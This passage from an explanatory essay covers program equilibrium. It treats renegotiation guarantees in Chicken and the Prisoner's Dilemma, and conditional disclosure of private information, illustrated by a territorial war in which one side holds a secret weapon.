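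With such lists, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. A player can safely accept improvements up to this point because they don't give the opponent a reason to hold out for more. In Chicken, this payoff is −1, the same as for swerving alone, whereas without renegotiation both drivers could get −10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is also −1, but mutual defection gives each player 0, so the guarantee is useless. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no better guarantee is possible in general, since players may hold out for different improvements beyond this point.

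The result also assumes that every program halts, reads the other's code accurately, and recognises whether that code follows the renegotiation template. Players must be certain that nobody will punish them for adding the modest outcomes to their lists, and must add these outcomes whenever doing so doesn't change their expected payoff. They must also coordinate on the same rule for picking from the overlap, though they have no conflict of interest over which rule to use.

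### Revealing secrets on conditions

Private information can also cause war. Clifton follows the political scientist James Fearon in considering private information and the difficulty of making binding commitments the most plausible reasons for rational parties to fight.

Suppose the territory is again worth 10 but war costs each side only 2. A thinks B would win a war with probability 40%, so A offers a lottery that gives B a 40% chance of getting the territory, which is worth 4 to B. But B has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. War is therefore worth 6 to B, so B fights, and A gets 0 on average. If A knew about the weapon, they could agree on a lottery with an 80% chance for B, worth 8 to B and 2 to A. Each would gain 2 compared with war.

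B can't convince A that it has the weapon just by saying so, because a weaker B would make the same claim. Showing A the weapon would prove that it exists, but might also teach A how to defend against it. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study programs that can reveal private information only if the other player's program meets a condition. B's program could reveal the weapon only to a program that will then accept the 80% lottery and won't use what it learns against B. The paper's folk theorem gives conditions under which players can reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium despite their private information, though worse equilibria may remain.

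This approach requires information that the other side can verify. B could prove that it has a weapon, but might have no way to prove how much it is willing to lose in a war. A's program also has to keep B's information hidden from A's generals. If they could see the weapon's design and then cancel the lottery, B would be safer keeping the design secret.
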